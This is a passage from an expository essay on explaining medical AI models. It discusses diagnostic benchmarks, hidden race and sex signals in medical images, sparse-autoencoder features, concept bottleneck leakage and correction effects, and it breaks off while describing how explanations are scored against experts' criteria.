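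The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, with textbooks and the internet for physicians | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard, without these references | | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A lead of 47 percentage points makes it harder to defend a preference for unaided human judgment. However, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked alone, without the specialist teams that such cases would normally involve. The study measured diagnoses and the estimated cost of tests, but not treatment or recovery. The journal's cases were medical puzzles with an answer to find, so the results are little help in estimating how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone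 with a cold.

MAI-DxO was still wrong on a fifth of the typical cases, and a doctor using it would need to know which ones. Microsoft plans to compare its assessments with doctors' own at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the first task there will be triage in emergency waiting rooms.

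### The patient who may be an exception

Supporters of explanation in domain terms can accept all these results and still object that they are averages. Suppose a model is right for only 50% of a small group that makes up 2% of patients, and for 96% of everyone else. In a test on 1,000 people, it makes about 10 mistakes among the 20 in the small group and 39 among the other 980. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and a doctor whose next patient belongs to the small group could not tell from that figure that the model is wrong for half of such patients. Testers can report results for the group separately, but only if they know it exists and have a name for it.

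In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation against critics who would rely on clinical evidence instead. They argue that even rigorous validation can't by itself keep people in control of AI systems. A doctor may know something about the patient that the model doesn't, and has to decide whether that information should change the model's answer.

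For example, suppose a patient says that a mole has grown in the past month. If the model's only input was a photograph, this is new information and the doctor should raise the estimated risk. The doctor needs only a list of the model's inputs to know this. An ulcer visible in the photograph is harder to deal with, because a doctor who can't tell whether it already affected the model's estimate may count it twice or not at all. An accurate explanation in dermoscopic terms would help here, but a figure for average accuracy could not.

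Drugs present the same difficulty, though. A trial shows that a drug helps more people than it harms, and doctors prescribe it without knowing whether it will help the next patient. They cope by using what is known about similar patients and by watching for side effects, and both methods have counterparts for models.

The first is calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 83% of the lesions to which it gives a 0.83 probability of melanoma are melanomas. It can then pass its least certain cases to a doctor. Suppose a model is wrong for 100 patients in 1,000, and its 200 least certain answers include 70 of those mistakes. If a doctor diagnoses these 200 patients without help and gets 40 wrong, the total falls from 100 mistakes to 70. This is almost as good as the 68 left by the better of the two doctors who checked explanations in the earlier example, and the doctor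 examines only a fifth of the patients.

The method fails when the model is wrong with high confidence. A network that relies on rulers may assign a high probability of cancer to a harmless mole with a ruler beside it. The pneumonia model's low risk estimates for asthma patients could even have been perfectly calibrated, because those patients did have a low risk in the records.

The second counterpart is monitoring, which can catch a fault that develops later, such as one caused by a new scanner. Software can compare the brightness and contrast of new images with those of the old ones and raise an alarm the same day. Detecting a rise in mistakes takes longer, because the hospital must first learn the correct diagnoses. If a model's error rate is 10%, the rate observed in *n* patients will typically differ from that by

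√(0.1 × 0.9 / n).

With 400 patients, the typical random error is 1.5 percentage points, so a rise in the model's error rate to 15% would stand out clearly. But if a fault makes the model wrong for half of a group in which it used to be always right, and that group is 2% of patients, the overall error rate rises by only one point. A hospital would need about 8,100 confirmed diagnoses before that rise was three times the typical random error. For common faults, monitoring probably protects patients better than asking each doctor to study an explanation. For rare faults, a doctor who recognises a bad reason could stop the mistake at the first patient, if the explanation includes the model's real reason.

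## Whether the field's vocabulary covers what models use

An explanation in clinical terms can include a model's real reason only if clinicians have a term for it. Hewitt and colleagues argued that people often lack such a term, using language models and a Go program as evidence. In medicine, the best-known cases are networks that use medical images to predict facts about patients that doctors couldn't see in those images.

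### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, the networks reached c-statistics of 0.91 to 0.98. Networks for mammograms, hand X-rays and neck X-rays reached about 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers regard race as a social category rather than a biological one, which makes these results harder to explain.

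They then tested the cues a doctor would suspect first. If a cue explained the predictions, it should predict race well by itself, or the network should fail without it.

| Suspected cue | Test | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 |
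| Age, sex, disease and build | Predict race from all of them | 0.65 at most |
| Dense bone | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of the cues came close to explaining the result. The tests are less conclusive than the table suggests, because they ruled out each cue only as the researchers measured it. Body-mass index, for example, doesn't measure where a person carries fat, and the researchers couldn't check whether some bone remained in the last test. It is harder to dismiss the c-statistic of only 0.75 that they got when they trained a network on data in which each racial group had the same mix of diseases. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may account for part of the drop, but disease could also matter more than the labels alone suggest.

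Gichoya and colleagues also tried to find out where in the image the information about race was. In most cases a network did almost as well with one ninth of the X-ray as with all of it. Networks did better than chance even on images shrunk to four pixels by four. They also predicted race well when trained on images filtered to leave only fine detail, which the radiologists on the team couldn't recognize as X-rays. Covering the areas that a heat map had marked reduced the c-statistic, but never below 0.67.

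A dermoscopic explanation can identify a pigment network at the lower left edge of a mole. Here there was no such location to identify, and nobody could describe in any vocabulary what the neural networks were responding to.

### Grey values and camera positions

Later researchers found some of the causes, which are fairly mundane. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the picture and kept only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. A model built from decision trees predicted race from these counts with a c-statistic of 0.77. The average brightness of different tissues had been useless in the earlier study, so the information probably lies in the distribution of the greys.

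The shades of grey in an X-ray depend on the patient's body, the exposure and the machine's processing. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter that found technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, to be major contributors. When patients are too ill to stand, staff usually X-ray them from the front instead of from behind, so the position can reflect how sick patients are and where they receive care.

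*RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that puts the differences between two sets of X-rays into words. Its developers compared images that a classifier had confidently labelled as showing White or Asian patients, and concluded that the classifier relied largely on non-biological cues. The comparison is limited evidence for this, because the two sets can differ in ways that the classifier doesn't use.

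*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reaches a similar conclusion about heart ultrasound. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, apparently by detecting other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and those predictions did not generalize well to other institutions. The chest X-ray results did generalize, so those networks must have used something common to several hospitals. Camera position could be one such feature, but nobody has shown that camera position and exposure together account for a c-statistic of 0.97.

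These networks were also trained to predict race, whereas a diagnostic network is not. Sutariya and Petersen took a network trained to recognise diseases and, without changing it, trained a new final step to predict race from its activations. The c-statistic was 0.64 on X-rays from the same collection and 0.62 on X-rays from another. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs left the first figure unchanged, lowered the second to 0.59, and hardly affected the diagnoses.

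So a diagnostic network seems to retain some information about race, though much less than an X-ray contains. This doesn't prove the network uses that information. According to Sutariya and Petersen, earlier work found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in one trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose added little. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* similarly reports that networks trained to judge breast density from mammograms could be adapted to predict race with a c-statistic of about 0.8, whether or not their original training had included racial variation.

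The evidence on the other side comes from a 2024 study led by Yuzhe Yang and Haoran Zhang, described in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The diagnostic models that were best at predicting demographic characteristics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. We would expect this correlation if the models used race as a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that they did.

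Radiographers have ordinary words for camera position and exposure, but a list of signs of disease doesn't include these features, just as it didn't include the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. The spread of greys is a harder case because, although an engineer can describe it exactly and a radiologist can understand the description, the radiologist can't look at an X-ray and see whether its greys are typical of Black patients.

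### Sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. It predicted the patient's sex with a c-statistic of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no sign in the retina that would let them tell a patient's sex.

The first heat maps highlighted features such as the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels. The fovea, the small pit that provides the sharpest vision, seems to matter too. In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues tested a similar network on patients from an eye hospital, and it was right for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease in the fovea.

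In 2020, Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured 112 healthy volunteers on features that specialists already had names for, including the shape of the optic disc, the colour around it and the angles between vessels. A formula that combined some of these measurements predicted sex with a c-statistic of 0.78. The comparison with the network's 0.97 is rough because the people were different, but the existing terms seem to capture a good part of what the network had found.

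In this case specialists already had most of the terms they needed, but they hadn't known that the features those terms describe differ between men and women. A surprising prediction is therefore poor evidence that a field needs new terms, at least until someone has tried to explain it with the existing ones.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions a network that predicts from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient feels. Emma Pierson and colleagues built it because Black patients report more pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same arthritis grade. The standard grade accounted for 9% of this racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. The X-rays evidently show some sign of pain that the standard grade doesn't record. It may have no name, or it may be a familiar sign that the grading system leaves out.

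### Splitting a network's activity into features

Yamashita and colleagues could only test features they had thought of, but sparse autoencoders find candidate features in the network itself. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied them to Merlin, a network that summarises an abdominal CT scan in 2,048 numbers. As with other activations, most of these numbers respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

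The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder converts the 2,048 numbers, *x*, into scores for 8,192 possible features and keeps only the 40 highest:

z = TopK(x · W_enc + b_enc), with K = 40.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers from those 40 scores:

x̂ = z · W_dec + b_dec.

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂ over thousands of scans. Because the autoencoder can use only 40 features to describe each scan, it does best if each feature stands for a pattern that many scans share.

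An invented example with two activations and three features shows how this can separate a mixture. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder use the same directions, the constants are zero, and only the highest score is kept.

| Scan | Activations | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Kept | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
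| 1 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | C | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | A | (3, 0) |

The first activation is 3 for both scans, so anyone naming it would have to find something that two quite different scans have in common. The features separate the scans but lose the 0.5 in the second one.

Unlike TCAV, this method does not require anyone to choose the concepts in advance. Holland and colleagues found features for tubes, drains and traces of surgery without looking for them.

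### Writing the names and checking them

A feature comes out of training as a number, such as 76. Holland and colleagues named theirs with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as follows:

1. They chose 20 patients with high values for the feature and 20 with values at or near zero.
2. Gemini read the patients' radiology reports or laboratory results and wrote one sentence about what set the first group apart.
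3. It then received that sentence and the records of 40 new patients in random order, and had to pick out the 20 with the feature.
4. The name counted as good if at least 75% of these choices were right.

A guesser would pass well under 1% of the time, so a name that passes is related to its feature. But the name can still be too broad, because the comparison patients have almost none of the feature. For example, "liver disease" might pass for a feature that responds only to advanced scarring of the liver. Holland and colleagues suggest making future tests much harder by comparing patients who have closely related features.

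Other groups have checked names differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested names for features of two image networks, BiomedParse and DINOv3, by having a language model that can process images choose the right name from five. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models of intensive-care records and asked four clinicians to rate names that a language model had written.

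| Study | Who checked the names | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues | Language model | 88.6% of features from report text and 52.5% of features from scans passed |
| Wesp and colleagues | Language model | Right name ranked first for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features |
| Yeo and colleagues | Four clinicians | Average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5 for 30 names |

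The 100 features in the second row responded most consistently to particular organs, so the rest would probably have done worse. The clinicians' ratings are encouraging, but they cover only 30 names from a dictionary of 1,280 features, and they mainly show that the names were plausible. A clinician can recognise "shock requiring drugs to raise blood pressure" as a sensible concept without knowing whether the feature responds to it.

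When Yeo and colleagues used their named features to write explanations of predictions, removing the names eliminated most of the advantage over ordinary methods. A wrong name would presumably be as persuasive as a correct one.

### How much of the model the features capture

Good names for features would be little use if the features left out most of what the network does. Wesp and colleagues found that ten features kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate how much the features kept, because they are shares of the c-statistic, and random guessing scores 0.5. BiomedParse scored 0.907 with all its activations and about 0.80 with ten features. Measured from 0.5 upwards, the ten features kept 73% of BiomedParse's performance and 61% of DINOv3's.

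The tasks were also easy to put into words. The networks had to recognize anatomy in CT and MRI images from a collection that excluded disease, and anatomists have named nearly everything in a healthy body. The result gives little evidence about whether ten nameable features would be enough to diagnose a tumor.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, examined a model that reads coded patient records. For 92.2% of the features in its seventh layer (numbered 6 in the paper), more than half of the responses were to one broad category, such as laboratory results, drugs or diagnoses. The researchers point out that this is a weaker property than being one concept. A feature that responded to blood sodium, cholesterol and liver enzymes would meet the more-than-half criterion, because all three are laboratory results.

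On average, each feature in that layer responded to about 30 kinds of entry. One feature combined a high level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, with a high white-cell count and treatment with salts such as potassium. A doctor knows every item and could imagine a patient with a heart attack and an infection, but it is harder to decide whether the combination is a concept or just a list.

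The features' instability is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to coin words for them. When Sainsbury and colleagues repeated training from different random starting points, only 21% of the features reappeared. Doctors would gain little from learning a word for a feature that will probably disappear when training is repeated. Yeo and colleagues did better with features restricted to a few measurements and particular periods of time. Between two runs, 77% of the measurements behind their features overlapped.

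The features can also lose information that matters. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of patients' records. In one collection, the model's full activations gave a c-statistic of 0.914 and the autoencoder's features gave 0.836. Counting the entries in each record did better than the features, at 0.864. In a second collection, the features did almost as well as the activations (0.871 and 0.880).

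Glyph also shows that a high share of nameable features doesn't mean that the names cover most of what the model uses. Its features from report text were the easiest to name, but replacing the full activations with those features lowered the average c-statistic for predicting disease from 0.72 to 0.63. With scans, the average stayed at 0.73, but only about half of the features had names that passed.

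### Glyph's features and later disease

Besides explaining Merlin, Holland and colleagues hoped to use these features to find early signs of disease that nobody had thought to look for. They used records from 41,628 patients who had an abdominal CT scan, and trained the autoencoders on part of a group of 14,652 at Stanford's main hospital. The autoencoders produced 4,285 features: 3,315 from the text of radiology reports, 627 from laboratory results and 343 from the scans.

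Holland and colleagues then tested each feature against 141 diseases and complications that began one to four years after the scan. That made 604,185 tests, of which about 30,000 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore divided the threshold by the number of tests, and 4,463 links between a feature and a higher risk of later disease still passed, involving 397 features.

Next, they checked the same links in patients who had played no part in the discovery.

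| Patients | Number | Links that held |
|---|---|---|
| Others at the same hospital | 3,667 | 69.3% |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic, in other states | 6,085 | 54.7% (scans and reports only) |

These are good results for features that nobody chose in advance. The community hospital's figure is probably the highest because it had the most patients, which makes a real link easier to confirm.

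A link can hold everywhere and still be uninformative about a disease. For example, fluid in the abdomen predicts liver cancer because a scarred liver can cause both. Holland and colleagues therefore adjusted each link for six facts about the patient, such as age and smoking, and for up to ten other features. At the discovery hospital, only 1,198 of the 4,463 links (26.8%) remained after adjustment. The feature for fluid in the abdomen had 68 links before adjustment, and 54 of them disappeared.

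They also compared Glyph with what doctors had already published. An AI agent searched 342,647 papers and assembled 411 markers for 21 diseases and complications. Adding ten Glyph features for each condition raised the average c-statistic from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was clear for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but there was none for dementia. So the scans and blood tests contain some information that the published markers miss, but not much.

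### Not written down, or no word for it

In the naming test, 47.5% of the scan features linked to later disease failed. Gemini was given only the radiologists' reports, not the scans, so it could name a feature only if radiologists routinely mentioned the pattern behind it. The figure is therefore the share of features that the reports did not consistently document, not the share for which medicine has no words.

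Feature I76 failed for this reason. It predicted later sepsis and pneumonia, but Gemini could not find a name for it in the reports. Radiologists then looked at the scans where the feature's value was highest and saw loops of bowel that were severely swollen and full of fluid. The pattern was easy to describe in existing terms once somebody had picked out the right images, as was the tumor adipose feature in colon cancer.

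I87 is a better candidate for a new word. It had links to 96 of the 141 conditions, more than any other feature, and 52 of those links survived the adjustment. Its value tended to be higher in patients whose gallbladder had been removed, but neither that nor liver disease fully explained the risk. The researchers covered small blocks of the scan in 15 patients and found that the feature depended on the liver, the spleen, the veins that connect them and the first part of the small intestine. All of these have names, but nobody has yet identified what I87 responds to in them. Holland and colleagues call it an uncharacterised pattern and think that Merlin may have learned a sign of disease that doctors haven't recognised.

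A feature that predicts two thirds of all the conditions tested may instead be a general measure of poor health that the adjustment only partly removed. It could also be several patterns that the autoencoder failed to separate, as Holland and colleagues acknowledge happened with some features. In that case, doctors would need several existing terms to describe it.

Reports can also leave out the extent of a finding. Holland and colleagues compared features of hardened and calcified arteries taken from scans with those taken from reports. After adjustment for the usual risk factors, the scan features still predicted later dementia, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.41 for each standard deviation. The report features did not (odds ratio 0.93). One likely reason is that radiologists write "moderate atherosclerosis" for many patients whose arteries differ considerably. The field has a term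 for the condition, but its three or four grades record less detail than a continuous measurement.

An explanation written in clinical terms could fail in any of these ways, and each has a different remedy. Radiologists can start reporting swollen bowel immediately. They could replace "moderate" with a measurement if software provides one. Only something like I87 would require a new term, and someone would first have to show that it is a single thing.

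### Asking experts what a changed picture shows

Naming a model's features from medical reports limits the possible names to what doctors write. Some researchers instead use a generative model to change an image and ask experts to describe the change.

DeGrave and colleagues, who had exposed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks, did this in 2023 with five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered each photograph just enough to change the classifier's answer. Dermatologists then compared the versions and named what had changed.

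A Google team led by Oran Lang applied a similar method in 2024 to eight prediction tasks, using retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays. They trained an image generator together with each classifier to find separate visual attributes that affected the classifier's output. They then strengthened or weakened one attribute at a time and showed the results to a panel. The panel included people who study the social causes of illness as well as doctors, because a pattern in medical images may have a cause outside the body.

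The findings from the two audits fall into three groups:

| | Melanoma classifiers | Google's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Known signs | Patterns of pigment in the lesion | Types of cataract, an enlarged heart |
| Shortcuts | Texture of the surrounding skin, colour balance | Underexposed X-rays, eye makeup |
| Possible new signs | | Differences between men's and women's retinas |

Eye makeup made a classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Women have less haemoglobin on average and wear more makeup, so makeup helps predict low haemoglobin even though it has nothing to do with blood. A medical ontology would probably leave out mascara, as the loan ontology left out credit history, but the panel named it easily.

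Some findings could belong in more than one row. The texture of the skin around a mole may reflect years of sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma. A dermatologist might reasonably count the texture as weak evidence, though it doesn't show whether this particular mole is cancerous.

The shortcuts in the table all have everyday names, so ordinary language was enough to describe them, though the clinical vocabulary was too narrow. This may be partly because of the method, since experts can only name changes they can see. They could easily miss a slight shift in the spread of greys, like the one that helps to predict race. A generator may also change two things together, such as the colour of a lesion and the skin around it, and the experts may mention only the more obvious one.

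An expert's name for a change is therefore still a guess. Yamashita and colleagues' work on the retina shows how to test such a guess. Researchers must define the proposed sign well enough to measure it in new patients, then check how much of the network's prediction the sign can reproduce without the network.

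## Whether a clinical word means the same inside the model

Developers of concept bottleneck models avoid this guesswork by choosing the clinical terms in advance. But a value labelled "end-diastolic volume" may not be anything a cardiologist would call a volume, even if the model's final answers are accurate.

### Heart volumes without a scale

Cardiologists judge how well a heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. They calculate it from the chamber's volume when it is fullest (end-diastolic) and emptiest (end-systolic):

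ejection fraction = 100 × (end-diastolic volume − end-systolic volume) / end-diastolic volume.

Volumes of 120 and 50 mL give 58.3%. So do volumes of 1.8 and 0.75 mL, which would fit in a teaspoon.

Han and Kim, in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, trained a bottleneck model on 7,460 ultrasound videos of the heart. It outputs a volume for each of 16 moments in a video, takes the largest and the smallest, and puts them into the formula. Nothing else affects the answer. One version learned only from the correct ejection fractions, and another also learned from the true volumes in millilitres. These are the results on 1,276 other videos:

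| | Trained on the ratio alone | Also trained on millilitres |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in ejection fraction | 6.89 points | 7.30 points |
| Average error in end-diastolic volume | 89.8 mL | 25.8 mL |
| Average error in end-systolic volume | 43.0 mL | 16.0 mL |
| Standard deviation of end-diastolic outputs (true value 45.7 mL) | 0.1 mL | 22.5 mL |

A network that predicted the ejection fraction without predicting volumes first had an error of 7.13 points, so the bottleneck did not make the answer worse. But in the version trained on the ratio alone, every "end-diastolic volume" was between 1.6 and 2.0 mL, while the true average was 91.6 mL.

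A model can't learn the right scale for end-systolic and end-diastolic volume from the ejection fraction, because multiplying both volumes by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged. Han and Kim had made this mistake themselves in an earlier design, which penalized errors in end-systolic volume divided by end-diastolic volume. That quotient is 1 minus the ejection fraction, so the penalty added no new information.

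The problem with these outputs goes beyond a wrong unit. The "end-diastolic volume" hardly varies, so nearly all the differences in ejection fraction must come from the "end-systolic volume", which ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 mL. With an "end-diastolic volume" of 1.8 mL, those two extremes give ejection fractions of 67% and 22%. The "end-systolic volume" is therefore almost the ejection fraction itself on a reversed scale. It still had a correlation of 0.63 with the true end-systolic volume, probably because a heart that pumps badly has more blood left in it after each beat.

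Doctors use end-diastolic volume to detect enlarged hearts. A cardiologist would immediately notice that a volume of 1.8 mL is implausible. But if the software multiplied every output by 50 to make it look normal, all patients would appear to have volumes of 80 to 100 mL, including those with badly enlarged hearts.

Training in millilitres fixed much of the problem, though the outputs still varied only half as much as the true volumes. All of these models were fairly weak. A standard video network had an ejection-fraction error of 4.81 points, compared with 9.10 for giving every patient the same figure. A better bottleneck model might keep more information about the volumes, but it couldn't learn their scale from the ratio alone.

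### Extra information in a concept's value

The heart model's values contained too little information. Researchers have written much more about the opposite fault, concept leakage, in which a value carries extra information. Suppose a melanoma model has a single concept, "atypical pigment network", but the network that predicts it also responds to rulers:

| Pigment network | Ruler in photograph | Concept value | Probability of melanoma |
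|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | Yes | 0.95 | 86% |
| Atypical | No | 0.75 | 73% |
| Typical | Yes | 0.25 | 27% |
| Typical | No | 0.05 | 14% |

If values above 0.5 count as "atypical", the concept is right every time, so an accuracy test would find no errors. Yet a ruler in the image raises the predicted probability of melanoma by 13 percentage points. A dermatologist comparing 0.95 with 0.75 would assume that the first lesion's pigment network is more clearly atypical.

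Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure of leakage from earlier work:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

Here *c* is the concept's true label, *ĉ* is the model's value for it and *y* is the diagnosis. H is entropy, as in the decision trees, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose the rows of the table each describe 100 lesions, of which 90, 60, 40 and 10 respectively are melanomas. Half of the lesions are melanomas, so H(y) is 1. Knowing whether the pigment network is really atypical reduces the entropy by 0.19. Knowing the model's value reduces it by 0.28, because the value also reveals the ruler. The leakage is the difference, 0.09. Moreau and colleagues use a similar formula to check whether the values of two concepts have more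 in common than their true labels do.

The subtraction can hide leakage, though. If the model also misjudges many pigment networks, the value it gives them loses some information about the diagnosis but gains some from the ruler, and the two effects can cancel out.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for specific extra information instead. They leave some known attributes out of the concept list, then test how much more a second network can learn about those attributes from the concept layer than it could learn from the true labels. This catches leakage that the subtraction would miss, but only for attributes that somebody has labelled, so a developer who had never thought of rulers couldn't test for them.

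The title refers to a gap in how people train these models. Training rewards each value for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. As Koh and colleagues wrote, the prediction is calculated from the input "entirely through the bottleneck", but the numbers in the bottleneck can hold information beyond the concepts they are named after.

In one test, a bottleneck model had to identify the shape of an object on a robot arm. The named concepts were other properties, such as the object's size and colour, which are almost useless for predicting its shape. The model got every concept right and also identified the shape 99.9% of the time. Versions designed to pass on only the concepts identified the shape only about a quarter of the time, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy came from information in the bottleneck other than the named concepts.

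The robot task is an extreme case because its concepts were nearly useless for the answer. On photographs of birds, the concept layer removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about the hidden attributes. An ordinary network's layer removed the same amount, so the bottleneck blocked no information about those attributes, though by this measure there was little to block.

Almudévar and colleagues propose penalizing anything in a value that the concept's true label can't predict. At its strongest setting, the penalty lowered the birds figure to 2.4%, and the share of species the model identified correctly fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

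### A defence of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from that loss of accuracy. Few lists of concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, and a model with no leakage cannot use whatever is missing. A strict bottleneck model that identified birds from only 22 concepts was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional, unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time, and it recognised the 22 named concepts about as well as the strict model did.

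Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the extra information includes everything in the image that helps with the answer and that the named concepts leave out.
- **Localisation:** the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that changes when someone corrects that concept.

To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong answers the model gives after every concept has been set to its true value. The penalty strongly affected how the model with 500 extra values used the named concepts. With the penalty, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted values for a typical species were also among the strict model's top five, compared with 2.0 without it. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5 on average.

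Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts often give only partial explanations, and struggles to see why anyone would choose the less accurate model. This is convincing for classifying birds, but in medicine there is a reason to choose it: the more accurate model's unnamed values could encode the presence of a ruler or the lettering on an X-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are dangerous but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. Although they are a general problem, catching them is one of the main reasons to want named concepts.

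A hospital might reasonably accept the leaky model if its display showed how much the unnamed values contributed to the score. That contribution is easy to calculate when the score is a weighted sum. A dermatologist who saw that the named signs had added 0.4 to the melanoma score and the unnamed values 2.1 would know that the signs were not the main reason for it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues would still call this a quasi-explanation.

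### Accurate corrections that make the answer worse

The TRACE study and Koh and colleagues both found cases in which accurate corrections made a bottleneck model's answers worse. Almudévar and colleagues also found that the error of ordinary bottleneck models could rise as people corrected more concepts, and they attribute this to leakage.

Corrections can also fail without any leakage. Take the earlier melanoma model, with weights of 2 for the pigment network, 3 for the blue-white veil and 1 for irregular dots, and a constant of −3. Suppose a lesion is a melanoma with a veil and a typical pigment network, and the model gets both signs wrong:

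| | Atypical network | Veil | Dots | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's values | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 31% |
| After correcting the network | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7% |
| After also correcting the veil | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 52% |

The first correction is accurate, but it removes a mistake that had partly cancelled out another one. A busy dermatologist might well stop there.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied such half-finished corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still do great harm when someone corrects a concept. They also trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts improved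 the predictions slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. A second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, reduced this share to 51.4%.

The 91.2% counts even tiny increases in error, so it sounds worse than it is. Verghese and colleagues measured error by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. At the worst point they found for each model, log loss was on average only 0.0054 higher than at the start. That is about the same as lowering the probability of the right species from 70% to 69.6%. But these figures are averages over many photographs, and a correction could do much more harm to the prediction for a single photograph.

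A model unaffected by corrections would show no harm from them, so less harm isn't always an improvement. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the harm and benefit of corrections separately in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. They used breast-ultrasound images labelled with BI-RADS terms, such as the shape of a lump's margin. One training method minimised the average error over the possible corrections, and another minimised the worst error. Both started from the same uncorrected predictions. Compared with the first method, the second reduced harm but reduced benefit even more in all 21 comparisons.

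In a further test on birds, the second penalty reduced harm for all 80 lists of concepts but also raised the log loss for all 80. Almost all of that increase was present before any corrections. Corrections have less room to do harm when a model's predictions are already worse, so developers should report how good the predictions are after corrections as well as how often corrections do harm.

These experiments also assume that the recorded label is the truth. For breast ultrasound, two specialists had labelled each image separately and a more senior one had settled their disagreements. The correct label is harder to establish in dermoscopy. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ten datasets that researchers use most often for bottleneck models, and classes the concept labels as subjective in all three that contain skin lesions. With subjective labels,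 one dermatologist might change "atypical" to "typical" and another might change it back.

### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

A language model learns clinical terms from medical text, so it can produce them without a concept layer. Its explanations can easily sound like a doctor's, but it is hard to know whether they describe the model itself.

Replicating an expert's reasoning and probing the model's were separate aims from early on. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, proposed collecting experts' explanations along with the labels and training a model to predict both. They said openly that their method tries to do only the first. They expected people to trust the system more when its explanations matched their own intuition. That is a good reason to want such explanations, but also to be wary of them, since people could come to trust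 the system without learning how it reasons.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a language model's explanations match what experts consider relevant. Three of its seven tasks are medical: identifying where it is safe to cut in gallbladder surgery, predicting cardiac arrest from a heart trace, and predicting sepsis from patient records. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from published research and experts revised it, leaving about 90% of the draft unchanged. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are at greater risk of rapid deterioration.

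A second language model then scores each explanation:

1. It breaks the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
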